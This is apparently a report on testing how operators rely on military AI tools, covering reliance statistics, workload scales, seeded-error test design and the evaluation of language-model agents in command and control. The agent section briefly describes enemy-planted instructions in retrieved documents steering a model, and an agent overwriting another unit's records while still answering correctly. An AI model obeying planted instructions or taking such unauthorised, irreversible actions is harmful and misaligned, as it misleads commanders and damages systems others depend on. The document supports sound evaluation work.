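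If accepting a wrong output is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, c* becomes 0. The second analyst then accepts outputs almost exactly as often as they should, even though the analyst and software together are less accurate than the software alone. If each wrong acceptance counts as 4 and each wrong rejection as 1, the first analyst's errors total 98, the second's 79 and the third's 50. The team has to decide how to weight the two kinds of error before it can say whether an analyst accepts too often.

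The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions follow normal curves of equal width, which may not hold for a classifier with a few strange failures. They also cannot be calculated if an analyst accepts none of the wrong outputs, because z(0) is infinite, so testers usually add a small amount to each count. Testers should calculate the values for each analyst before averaging, since pooled counts can hide one person who accepts everything. Test planning should settle how many trials and system errors are needed, but one analyst's 55% is fairly uncertain when it is based on 40 errors.

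### Workload, and a dispute over pilots' scales

An analyst who has no time to check a label may accept it however well they understand the system, so testers also measure workload. The most common tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland derived it from 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulation, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*. After a task, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, a higher score means worse performance.

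The two common ways to combine the ratings are a plain average and a weighted average. Suppose an operator rates mental demand 80, physical demand 10, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40 and performance 40. The plain average is 50. In the original method, which uses weights, the operator also compares the six dimensions in pairs, 15 in all, and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each dimension's weight is the number of times the operator chose it. If mental demand is chosen five times, time pressure four, effort three, performance two, frustration once and physical demand never, the weighted score is 980/15, or about 65. A TLX score reported without the method is therefore hard to interpret.

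HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue of questionnaires, gives the index only 38% on a checklist of good practice in scale development. That rating covers how the index was developed and documented, and does not show that the index fails to detect differences in workload. A more practical problem is that the easiest way for operators to reduce their workload is to stop checking the system's output. An analyst who accepts every label may report a low workload, so testers should read workload scores alongside the reliance table.

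Test pilots use the Cooper-Harper scale of 1969 to rate how an aircraft handles, answering a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to a rating from 1 to 10. The Bedford scale uses the same kind of decision tree for workload. The pilot answers whether the task could be completed, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. A rating of 3 means the pilot had enough spare capacity for all desirable additional tasks, and 10 means the pilot abandoned tasks. The Modified Cooper-Harper scale also adapts the original to workload, including in jobs that do not involve flying.

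The CDAO's voluntary framework advises test teams against using the Bedford and Modified Cooper-Harper workload scales for AI-enabled systems. The design of the scales offers some support for this advice. A single rating does not show whether the workload came from time pressure, frustration or mental effort, which a team needs to know to improve the classifier's display. The ratings are also ordinal, meaning that a 6 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily twice as bad, so an average of several pilots' ratings has no clear meaning.

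In Defense Acquisition (2025), the magazine of the Pentagon's acquisition university, former FAA test pilot Robert Joslin describes the Cooper-Harper and Bedford scales as long-established tools for judging pilot and aircraft together, but says that nobody has yet developed a rating scale tailored to testing aircraft with AI. His proposed Pilot Intervention Rating Scale keeps their decision tree, but the evaluator uses it to record whether the pilot had to step in, how serious the situation was and whether an existing procedure covered it. Ratings run from 1, for an existing normal procedure, to 6, for an emergency in which the pilot had to improvise.

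The two positions are partly compatible. Joslin's remark about the missing scale gives the CDAO's warning some support, and he does not claim that Bedford measures workload well when a pilot works with AI. He keeps the format because pilots can use it easily in flight, when filling in six ratings may be impractical. A flight-test team with years of Bedford ratings for the same aircraft could reasonably keep collecting them for comparison and add NASA-TLX after landing. Undecided teams could try several scales in a rehearsal and compare them, using a 1992 paper by Hill, Iavecchia and colleagues as a model. *Comparison of Four Subjective Workload Rating Scales* compared NASA-TLX, Modified Cooper-Harper and two others on sensitivity, acceptance by operators, and the resources and special procedures each scale required.

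Joslin's scale can miss over-reliance. If the pilot does not intervene, the decision tree leads to a normal condition with no safety consequences, even when the pilot is following a runway outline drawn around a taxiway. Joslin asks evaluators to check whether each intervention was appropriate, but they would also have to look for needed interventions that the pilot did not make. The article proposes the scale but reports no trials of it.

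### Linking the measures to one mission outcome

The CDAO advises test teams to link behaviour, surveys and interviews to the same mission outcome. Razin and Alexander also recommend combining trust surveys with behavioural or physiological measures. If a team instead reports average trust for the week, average workload for the day and total errors for the whole test, nobody can tell how trust, workload and errors were related.

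For the vehicle classifier, the outcome might be the number of harmless vehicles that analysts report as possible targets. Suppose two analysts each report three buses as possible targets in an hour. The logs show that both accepted the labels within four seconds and never zoomed in. The first analyst has a high TOAST score, reports little time pressure, and says in the interview that a score above 90% means the software has already checked the vehicle. The second has low trust and rates time pressure at 90. This analyst knew the labels were doubtful but was watching two video feeds and had to neglect one.

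More practice with the classifier's errors could help the first analyst but would do little for the second, who needs a colleague or one fewer feed to monitor. Their reliance tables would be identical, so the tables would not show which kind of help each analyst needs.

In interviews, people tend to reconstruct their reasons once they know how things turned out. The interviewer should therefore replay the clip soon after the run and, before revealing that the vehicle was a bus, ask what the analyst saw, expected and considered doing.

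## Planning and running the test of operator and system together

To create situations in which it can measure reliance, the team has to plan who takes part, what they see and how often the system fails before the first run. If the vehicle classifier makes no mistakes during the test, the team won't learn how analysts handle them. But if it makes far more than usual, analysts will check labels they would accept on an ordinary shift.

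### A claim that the test can refute

The plan starts from a claim that the results could contradict. "The classifier supports analysts" is too vague, because almost any result would fit it. A testable claim might read: "On rear roads, analysts who have taken the standard course and watch one video feed accept at most 10% of version 3's false 'armoured vehicle' labels and at least 85% of the true ones, within 30 seconds." If the analysts meet this standard, the team still doesn't know how they would do with two feeds or version 4.

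The testers also have to know what every vehicle really was. They can film known vehicles on a range, or use old drone video where other evidence establishes what each vehicle was. If they rely on another analyst's reading of the video, they may count that analyst's mistakes as correct answers.

### Analyst alone, classifier alone, both together

The test needs both baselines because the analyst and classifier together may do better than the unaided analyst but worse than the classifier alone. Testing the classifier alone takes little effort because testers only have to run the clips through the software. They also need a rule that turns labels into reports, such as "report every vehicle labelled armoured with a score above 90%". They should use the best rule they can find, since a poor one would make the analyst's contribution look larger than it is.

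Every analyst should work both with and without the classifier, so that differences in skill between analysts don't distort the comparison. Analysts would remember clips they had already seen, so the testers split the clips into two sets of similar difficulty, A and B. With 12 analysts, three watch set A unaided and then set B with the classifier, and three watch A with the classifier and then B unaided. The other six are divided the same way but start with set B. This keeps practice, or any difference in difficulty between the sets, from favouring one way of working.

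Testing the human and the AI separately can't replace the combined runs, because the combined result may fall outside the range between the two baselines. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) simulated a ground vehicle crossing a mined area while a drone scanned the roads ahead. A human or an AI classified each road as clear or not clear and chose the route. The AI was faster, but its performance varied more with the terrain. Several ways of dividing the work between them produced results outside the range of the human-only and AI-only baselines. Enlarging the map also changed how some arrangements compared with others, even though the density of bombs and the confidence of human and AI stayed the same.

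No people took part in these simulations. In one arrangement, the simulated human accepted the AI's classifications more readily after each correct one, and raised the required confidence by 20% after the vehicle encountered a bomb. Real operators may react quite differently. The study is a good reason to test the operator and system together, and to test them again if the unit changes the number of feeds or the area each analyst covers. But we cannot use it to predict the results.

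### Ordinary operators

The analysts in the test should have the same training and spread of experience as those who will use the classifier. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems repeats the CDAO's advice to assess training with representative users rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked ("golden") crews. An engineer who has spent a year with the classifier knows about cases like the bus on the dirt track, and hand-picked analysts may identify vehicles so well that they hardly need its label. Both would probably catch more errors than the analysts who will later use the classifier.

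Volunteers can also skew the result, because people who sign up to try an AI tool may like such tools more than their colleagues do. Analysts who helped design the display are valuable earlier in development, but they know too much about the classifier to take part in the final test. A working commander should receive the operator's recommendations, not a member of the test staff who already knows the right answer, because the claim may depend on what happens to those recommendations.

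### Conditions, seeded errors and workload

The clips should come from inside the operating envelope (for the classifier, perhaps clear ground), from its edge (patchy snow) and from beyond it (thick fog, or vehicle types missing from the training set). The February guidebook suggests prioritising unusual cases and conditions the training data covered thinly. Testers can use software to find such cases. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September, describes automatic domain randomisation, in which a program varies the weather, light, terrain and sensor noise to produce far more scenes than staff could write by hand. An analyst can watch only a few hundred clips, so the team could run the classifier on thousands of generated scenes and show analysts a selection of those where it behaves oddly.

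As in the snow example, the average depends on the mix of conditions, so a test weighted towards difficult clips will understate how well analysts perform on an ordinary shift. Testers should report the results for each condition separately, so that a commander can weight them by how often each condition is expected in a particular area.

Outside the system's operating envelope, the right response is often to stop using its label. The scoring therefore has to credit an analyst who asks for a second sensor in fog, even if the analyst doesn't identify the vehicle.

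Waiting for errors to occur naturally works only for common ones. On the rear road in the earlier example, 49 of every 1,000 vehicles got a false "armoured vehicle" label, so a shift with 200 vehicles would include about ten of these errors. An error that affects one vehicle in 2,000 would take about 100 such shifts to appear ten times. Testers therefore add errors to the test, called seeded errors, to see whether operators catch them.

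The best seeded errors are mistakes the classifier has made on recorded video. If testers type a false label over a clip, they may produce an error the model would never make, such as labelling a small red car an armoured vehicle with 99% confidence, and analysts will spot it too easily. The errors should include both missed vehicles and false labels, at high and low confidence. The test should also include correct labels from the same conditions, as training should.

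A seeded error must also produce its usual side effects, which the simulated fault in Boeing's 737 MAX test did not. If a dirty camera lens causes the runway detector's error, the pilot in the simulator should see the blurred picture and any alerts the dirt would set off. If an error could cause real harm, the team should use a simulator or give a safety pilot the means to intervene.

The February guidebook recommends measuring workload in normal and abnormal conditions, as far as safety allows, and checking whether operators still understand the system's information during realistic peaks in workload. The drone analyst might have one feed in some runs and two in others, with a commander asking questions over the radio. Every analyst should encounter seeded errors at both levels of workload. If all the difficult errors fell in the busy runs, testers couldn't tell whether the analysts' mistakes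 were due to the difficulty of the errors or to the workload.

### Free play and the choice not to use the system

A script covers only the uses that its writers thought of. In free play, the testers give operators a mission and let them decide how to carry it out, and the people playing the enemy can also improvise. For example, analysts might start searching only the vehicles that the classifier labels "unknown", or a commander might read labels off a shared screen before the analyst has checked them. The CDAO calls behaviour that arises from such interactions "emergence". The February guidebook includes the CDAO's advice to set aside resources for free play and investigate whatever turns up.

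Free play cannot provide error rates, because no two runs present the same problems, but the team can use it to decide which scripted test to write next. In the commander's case, the testers could seed errors on the shared screen and count how many affect a decision before the analyst corrects them.

In most runs, operators should also be free to ignore the system or switch it off. Reliance is a choice, so a test that requires people to use the system cannot measure it. If the test rules require analysts to open every label, the logs will show full use, but the same analysts may stop using the system soon after fielding. In the European HAIKU project, air traffic controllers who had tried a digital assistant said they would probably use it when they were busy. One reason they gave for not using it all the time was to keep their own skills from fading. A test that forced them to use it in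 quiet traffic would have measured a way of working they did not intend to adopt.

The drawback is that analysts who switch the classifier off will not see its errors. The team can add a few runs in which analysts must use it, to see how well they catch errors when they do look at the labels, but should report those results separately. Supervisors must not reward analysts for using the classifier more often, because then the choice to use it is no longer free.

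### From mock-up to operational test

The team should first answer the questions that take little time or money. For example, a drawing of the screen can reveal that analysts cannot tell a missing label from a frozen video link, and the team can fix that in an afternoon. Finding the same problem after months of software development might delay the programme. The February guidebook recommends putting AI-enabled systems in front of operational users "early and often", including through mock-ups. It also distinguishes what to test during development from what to test in operational conditions. The simulation stage and the examples in this table apply that advice to the vehicle classifier.

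| Stage | Main purpose | Example with the vehicle classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Early mock-up | Settle who does what, and whether people understand the display | Analysts explain what they think each symbol means |
| Simulation | Expose operators to rare, dangerous or repeated errors | Twelve analysts watch recorded clips with seeded errors |
| Developmental test | Test separate functions in detail and find faults | Analysts correct labels while testers vary snow and video quality |
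| Operational test | Test the whole arrangement under realistic conditions | Ordinary analysts work a night shift on live video for a commander |

The guidebook advises testing usability function by function during development, then across the whole set of connected systems in the operational test. A button that analysts find easily in a quiet room may be hidden behind a chat window at a real ground station.

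The September guidebook covers systems that act physically in the world and excludes decision aids that do not. It would cover a drone that chose its own path to follow a truck, but not the classifier. Some of its advice applies to both. If a person must approve each action, the Department of Defense recommends testing mainly whether the interface conveys the system's recommendation well enough for an informed decision. If a person supervises and intervenes only when necessary, it recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person then responds effectively. These tests often need simulated or controlled conditions. The guidebook describes the Pentagon's own models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

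Before live tests, the guidebook recommends a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops between people and machines, and look for commands that would be dangerous if given at the wrong time or not given at all. They then work out how each of these errors could happen. In a case study the guidebook cites (Bowers and Thomas, 2023), experts applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after it had gone through the mandatory safety reviews. They found 50 further safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe might itself have been unsafe.

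The method gives no probabilities, and its quality depends on who carries it out, so the count of 50 issues does not show how many accidents the analysis prevented. Its results can help testers decide which errors to seed. For example, an ambiguous handover that experts found on paper would be good to test in a simulator when the pilot doesn't expect it.

### How many operators and how many errors

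If 12 analysts each see 10 seeded errors and none of them accepts any, the team has 120 observations. These are not independent, because an analyst who accepts one wrong label is more likely than the others to accept another. The within-operator correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 when an analyst's decision on one error does not help predict their decision on the next, and 1 when each analyst accepts either all the errors or none.

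For k operators who each meet m errors, the number of independent observations that would be worth as much is roughly

effective observations = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 120 observations are worth about 43.

Seeing no acceptances does not mean that the true acceptance rate is zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent observations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

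upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 120 the bound is 2.5%, and for n = 43 it is about 7%. A team that ignored the correlation would therefore report a bound little more than a third of the correct one. A bound of 7% still supports the claim that analysts accept at most 10% of false labels. But if analysts accepted three of the 120 errors, equivalent to about one in 43, the bound would rise to about 11% and no longer support the claim.

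More operators help much more than more errors per operator. The following designs all assume a correlation of 0.2 and no accepted errors:

| Operators | Errors each | Total observations | Effective observations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 43 | 7% |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 50 | 6% |
| 24 | 5 | 120 | 67 | 4% |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 120 | 2.5% |

With 12 operators, the effective number cannot exceed 12/0.2 = 60, however long the test lasts. Another week of testing with the same operators therefore adds less information than it might seem.

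The bound depends heavily on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.4, the original design would be equivalent to only 26 independent observations, and even a perfect result would leave a bound of about 11%, too high to support the claim. If no operator accepts an error in the final test, the team cannot estimate the correlation from it, because the results show no differences between operators. The team can instead estimate it from rehearsals in which operators accept some errors, or calculate the bound for several plausible values. The formula is also approximate, and some more detailed models of how operators differ give a bound of 5 or 6% for a correlation of 0.2.

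### Why operators are more watchful in a test

Ten errors per person help the statistics but change how people behave. Analysts who keep finding wrong labels start to look for them. They also know they are being tested and may suspect traps. In service, after weeks of correct labels, they have less reason to check.

This change can happen without carelessness. The first analyst in the reliance example could tell right outputs from wrong ones moderately well (d′ = 1.41). If 20% of outputs are wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, that analyst makes the fewest mistakes by accepting about 61% of the wrong outputs. If only 1% are wrong, the figure rises to over 99%, because an output that looks doubtful is still very probably right. Real analysts do not calculate like this, but the example shows how far the acceptance rate for wrong outputs can rise without the analyst getting worse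 at telling right from wrong.

To approximate normal conditions, testers can schedule long runs in which the classifier errs at its usual rate, with a single seeded error late in the shift. They can then do the runs with frequent errors and compare how many errors analysts catch in each. If analysts catch nine in ten errors when errors are frequent but only half of the single late ones, the lower rate is the better indication of how they will perform in service.

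A single late error provides little data, however, because each operator can be surprised for the first time only once. After that, the analyst knows the classifier can be wrong about a crane truck and will look at the next one differently. A test with 12 operators therefore yields only 12 first surprises, and even if all 12 operators catch the error, the upper bound on the acceptance rate is 22%. Lowering that bound to 10% would take 29 operators, all of whom caught the error. The earlier calculation for the runway detector required pilots to catch 99% of unflagged errors. To support that figure, about 300 pilots would each have to catch their first unflagged error, which is another reason not to let safety depend on pilots achieving that rate.

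Testers can get a little more data from a small group by using different kinds of error, since an analyst who has seen a mislabelled crane truck may still be surprised by a missed bus. But the first surprise probably makes people more alert in general. If half the unit takes the test on Monday, they may also tell the other half about the crane truck, so the testers should vary the first error between groups or ask the Monday group not to discuss the test until everyone has finished.

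### The Air Force's battle-management experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments in Las Vegas on battle management, in which a crew directs aircraft and weapons as a fight develops. The series was called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first experiment ran for two weeks in April, according to *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*, a report republished by CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre. US and Canadian operators worked alongside software developers, who built small programs for particular decisions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality".

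The second experiment, in July, dealt with choosing an aircraft and weapon for a given target. Six industry teams and one in-house team took part, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The developers first watched crews working without AI and built their tools around what they saw. They then took part in a comparison that included human-only teams as a baseline. Both the early observation and the human baseline were good practice.

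The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than the human-only teams. Two vendors each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, which averages about 300 solutions and three minutes per problem. A person spending ten seconds on each solution could check only 18 in three minutes, and would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000.

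An operator with so many options has to rely on a shortlist, so the quality of the decision depends on how the software ranks the options and whether the operator notices a bad one near the top. The speed and the number of options compare machines with people and don't measure either of these. They would be the same whether a crew examined every recommendation or always took the first. The hallucinations that The War Zone reported would have made good test cases, because a tester could record which operators rejected a nonsensical option, how long they took and how busy they were.

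A third experiment followed in September. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* describes the aim as both better and faster solutions. Experiments this short cannot show how crews would rely on a tool after using it for months without trouble.

Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the experiments. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron operates the Las Vegas centre, told the Department of War that the centre allows "rigorous testing while maintaining operational fidelity". That may well be true of the facilities, but an independent evaluator would still want to see each crew's decisions with and without the tools. The DASH events were well designed for trying out ideas early with real operators, but their published speed figures could not support a decision to field the tools.

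### HAIKU's simulations with pilots and controllers

HAIKU, an EU-funded research project, worked on AI assistants for cockpits and control towers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes prototypes that licensed pilots and controllers used in simulations. One assistant helps a lone pilot after a sudden event, which can disrupt a person's thinking for about 20 seconds. It directs the pilot to the instruments that matter, and the pilot can start or stop it at any time. Another helps a crew choose a different airport based on factors such as fuel, runway length and passengers' connections. The pilots can accept its first proposal, study its reasons for three airports, or find their own solution.

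The tower assistant suggests the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, use it to explain how the project assessed its designs. A human-factors specialist leads a review with the design owner, an AI developer and one or more operational users who have tried the prototype. Their method has three main steps:

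1. The group works through about 160 questions on subjects such as the display, explanations and AI failure. For each one, it decides whether the design meets the requirement, needs to change, or is too immature to judge. It can also set a question aside as irrelevant.
2. It draws a diagram of what the person and the AI each know, calculate and do from moment to moment.
3. It goes through the diagram and asks what could go wrong with procedures, equipment, surroundings and people.

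In one scenario, an arriving aircraft flies faster than expected, leaving too short a gap for another aircraft to take off. The assistant moves the arrival up the order, and arrows on the controller's screen mark the change. Some participants missed the arrows in the first round of simulations, so the reviewers noted that the arrows might have to be more noticeable. In another scenario, the connection between the AI and the screen fails, and the controller keeps looking at an order that the system no longer updates. The group concluded that controllers always need to be able to see whether the connection works. It also proposed adding the assistant to the checklist for handovers between controllers.

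Each analysis takes one to five days, so a team can repeat it several times during development. Answering the 165 questions in the 2025 version took about a day per prototype. For the startle assistant, this identified 27 issues to consider in the design or the next simulations, including whether its guidance might interfere with other alerts in an emergency.

Members of the project reported these results and judged the method mainly by whether design teams found it useful and changed their designs. That is a reasonable first standard, but it does not show how many important problems the method misses. A review group can recognise that a controller might follow an outdated order without knowing how often controllers would do so. Most questions about training and organisational readiness also had to wait because the cockpit and tower prototypes were not mature enough. To find out whether controllers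 notice a lost connection, a test team would have to cut the connection during a busy simulated hour and measure how long controllers keep following the old order.

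## Assessing language-model and agent tools for military command

Suppose the drone unit adds a tool that answers its commander's questions. The commander types "Which military vehicles moved towards the bridge last night?" and reads "Three armoured vehicles crossed before dawn and are now in the wood." A language model wrote that answer. It is also a learned system, trained to continue a text one word or word fragment at a time. If the tool is an agent, the model first searched the classifier's records, opened clips, compared them with intelligence reports and perhaps requested a second look from another unit. Because the US test manual does not cover generative AI, a test team has to work out which methods still apply.

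### What changes when the output is text

The vehicle classifier shows a score next to its label, but the sentence about three vehicles has no score and would read just as smoothly if the video showed only two. The probabilities the model calculates are for the next word given the words so far, so a high probability for the word "three" is not the probability that three vehicles crossed. Developers can have the model add "probably" or "high confidence", but it generates those words in the same way, so testers would have to compare them with observed accuracy before anyone relied on them.

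The same request can also produce different answers, because the program usually picks each word partly at random. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which repeated runs differed even under settings that users expected to prevent this. Two staffs could give the same planning tool the same problem and get different plans, even if neither made a mistake.

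The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. "Which armoured vehicles crossed?" suggests that some did, so it may get a different answer from "Did any armoured vehicles cross?" Richard and colleagues cite a study in which language models used as safety judges changed their verdicts when researchers reworded the grading rules without changing their meaning. Retrieved documents can also change the answer, because the model may treat a sentence in one of them as an instruction. An enemy could plant such a sentence, and a commander who didn't open the document would not see it.

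### A chain of twenty steps

An agent may search, read and compare many times before the operator sees anything. If each of 20 independent steps is right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of such chains therefore contain at least one error. With 50 steps, the share without errors falls to 36%. For 95% of 20-step chains to have no errors, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

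In practice, steps are rarely independent, because each one works from the output of earlier ones, and errors may cluster in difficult requests. Suppose no step ever fails on the easy half of requests, while each step is right 96% of the time on the difficult half. The average per step is still 98%, but 72% of chains are free of error (all the easy ones and 44% of the difficult ones). A later step may also correct an earlier mistake. The 67% is therefore only a rough guide to how quickly small error rates add up, and testers still have to measure whole chains.

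An agent can give a correct final answer after taking a bad step. For example, it might report the three vehicles correctly after overwriting a record that another unit depends on. Richard and colleagues point out that testers who grade only the final answer miss wrong tool choices and irreversible side effects. Operators who see only the answer also miss them. If one of an agent's 20 steps is wrong and an analyst checks five at random, the chance of finding it is one in four.

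### The August 2026 paper on testing agents

Richard and colleagues studied agents in command and control, the work through which a commander directs forces. They went through 26 public documents on testing AI, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 testing practices, which they sorted under eight dimensions. For the commander's agent, these raise questions like the following:

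| Dimension | Question for the commander's agent |
|---|---|
| Functional performance | Does it answer typical questions correctly? |
| Non-functional performance | Is it fast enough on a busy night, and does it work with the unit's other systems? |
| Robustness | What happens when the video is poor or an enemy interferes? |
| Behavioural stability | Does the same question lead to similar steps and answers across runs, sessions and updates? |
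| Differential performance | Is it worse in some kinds of terrain or operation? |
| Security | Can an outsider manipulate its model, tools or memory? |
| Safety | Does it avoid harmful actions outside the agreed limits? |
| Human-machine teaming | How well do commander and agent perform together, including delegation, trust and override? |

The study mainly argues that established test methods rest on eight assumptions, such as that a system stays the same until someone declares a change, and that agents weaken all of them. It included no tests of agents or operators, and its evidence is mostly inference from how agents work, plus about a dozen interviews with people the researchers knew. The researchers acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They also propose ten claims that testers might be able to support, such as that an agent can be trusted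 in one narrowly defined role. Many of the methods they suggest come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them for military command.

The ten claims do not cover whether an operator can supervise the agent. Richard and colleagues left this out because it requires experiments with people, which their review did not cover, and because nobody can tell whether an operator relies on an agent too much until testers have measured how reliable the agent is. They call it the largest remaining gap. The human-machine teaming dimension therefore has a one-line definition and a discussion of what makes supervision difficult, but no test procedure. Test teams would have to build one for each of the dimension's three parts.

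Delegation means the commander sets a goal and the agent works out the actions. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit to a different support area and moving a unit that protects the main attack. The second move would expose the attacking force an hour before it sets off. Few commanders would knowingly delegate that move, though a tester might count both as the same kind of action. Testers could give commanders a list of ten actions, ask which ones the agent may take without approval, and compare the answers with the agent's actual permissions.

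Trust is hard to judge from approvals because a high approval rate, as with the classifier, does not show whether officers reject bad recommendations. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when and why operators reject a recommendation, but a team also needs to deliberately insert bad recommendations.

To override an agent, the operator needs to notice the problem and have the authority and time to act. Cancelling a task may not stop the parts that the agent has handed to other agents, and a claim that the operator has corrected may return from the agent's stored memory. Testers could have operators cancel a task, ask them what they believe is still running, and compare their answers with the log.

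### What carries over from ordinary tests

Most of the test plan for the classifier also works for language-model and agent tools. The team still needs ordinary operators, a realistic workload, seeded errors, a comparison with people working without the tool, and a claim that the results could contradict. Three parts of the plan need larger changes.

First, the agent needs more test runs than the classifier. Testers could play a clip to the classifier once, since a fixed model gives the same label to the same pixels. They should run the agent through one scenario many times with the same model version, tools and starting memory. Suppose the agent reports three vehicles in 17 of 20 runs, reports two vehicles in two runs, and mistakes the bridge for another in one. A single run would probably have shown only the usual answer of three vehicles. Even if the agent were right in all 20 runs, the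 95% upper bound on its error rate for that scenario would be 14%. The team should then repeat the scenario with differently worded requests.

This variation also complicates tests with people, because each analyst might see a different answer. Richard and colleagues describe software that records everything an agent receives from its model, tools and sources, so that testers can replay a run. A team could show 12 analysts the same recorded runs, including one that went wrong. But a recording cannot respond when an analyst intervenes, so tests in which analysts override the agent still need a live one.

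Testers must also check whether operators trace claims to their sources. They might prepare a report with 12 linked claims and make three of the links faulty: one cites a document that does not exist, one cites a document that contradicts the claim, and one cites a document that supports the claim but is years out of date. They record whether the analyst opens each link, notices the fault and withholds the claim. The third fault is the hardest to catch because the document exists and supports the claim. An analyst who spends 40 seconds on each link needs eight minutes to check all 12, and can check only four in three minutes.

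The last change is to test whether the operator knows what the agent has already done. Testers can freeze the run, as in SAGAT, and ask the operator which actions the agent has completed, which it has only proposed and which can still be undone. An operator who thinks a completed action is only a proposal will not try to reverse it, so testers should count that mistake separately. The same questions are useful when one officer takes over from another. Richard and colleagues warn that an agent's memory can mix observations with the agent's inferences, leaving the new officer unable to tell them apart.

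### What officials have said on the record

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. Its first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network does not select or strike targets by itself. The announcement promises "rigorous testing" but does not describe how a commander should check an option.

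Agent Network builds on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines drone video, satellite images, reports and other data. In September a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that in the war against Iran, AI helped staff process information while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when (The New Indian Express, 2026, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*). His statement does not show how closely the person approving a strike examines the evidence.

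MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, as saying that people check the agents' work every day and that the command decides step by step what agents may do alone. Planting errors in the agents' work would show whether those daily checks are thorough.

Training may lag behind use of these tools. About 1.2 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot service, since December 2025, but only about 26,000 had completed AI training, according to Mehr News' *گوگل عاملهای هوش مصنوعی به پنتاگون میدهد*, a Persian summary of a report by the technology site Engadget. Later courses were fully booked. These figures cover unclassified work, not targeting.

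### What rests on press reports and unnamed sources

According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Washington Post and the Guardian reported in March that Maven contained Anthropic's language model Claude and that the system suggested and ranked hundreds of targets in Iran. Unnamed sources told CBS News that the US operation was likely using Claude, but the outlet's *How the military is using AI in war* noted that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using AI.

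The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that language models raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she also describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept". At ten minutes each, 5,000 targets a day would take 833 hours of work, or about 104 people on eight-hour shifts. Not every processed target is struck. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of just over 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

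The most serious case is the missile strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, in which a UN mission counted 157 deaths. The site had once been part of a military compound. Officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg about the Pentagon's internal inquiry said that an analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* relays their further claim that some Central Command staff expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites other unnamed sources who blamed people,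 not AI. As of 23 October, the inquiry was unpublished and AI's role was unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

If the officials' account is right, those staff were relying on a check that the system did not perform. A test with a deliberately planted outdated record could have exposed this misunderstanding before the war. The case is weaker evidence about language models in particular, because Maven combines many kinds of software. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter. Operators now need to know which faults those tools miss.

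### Early use with feedback, or testing first

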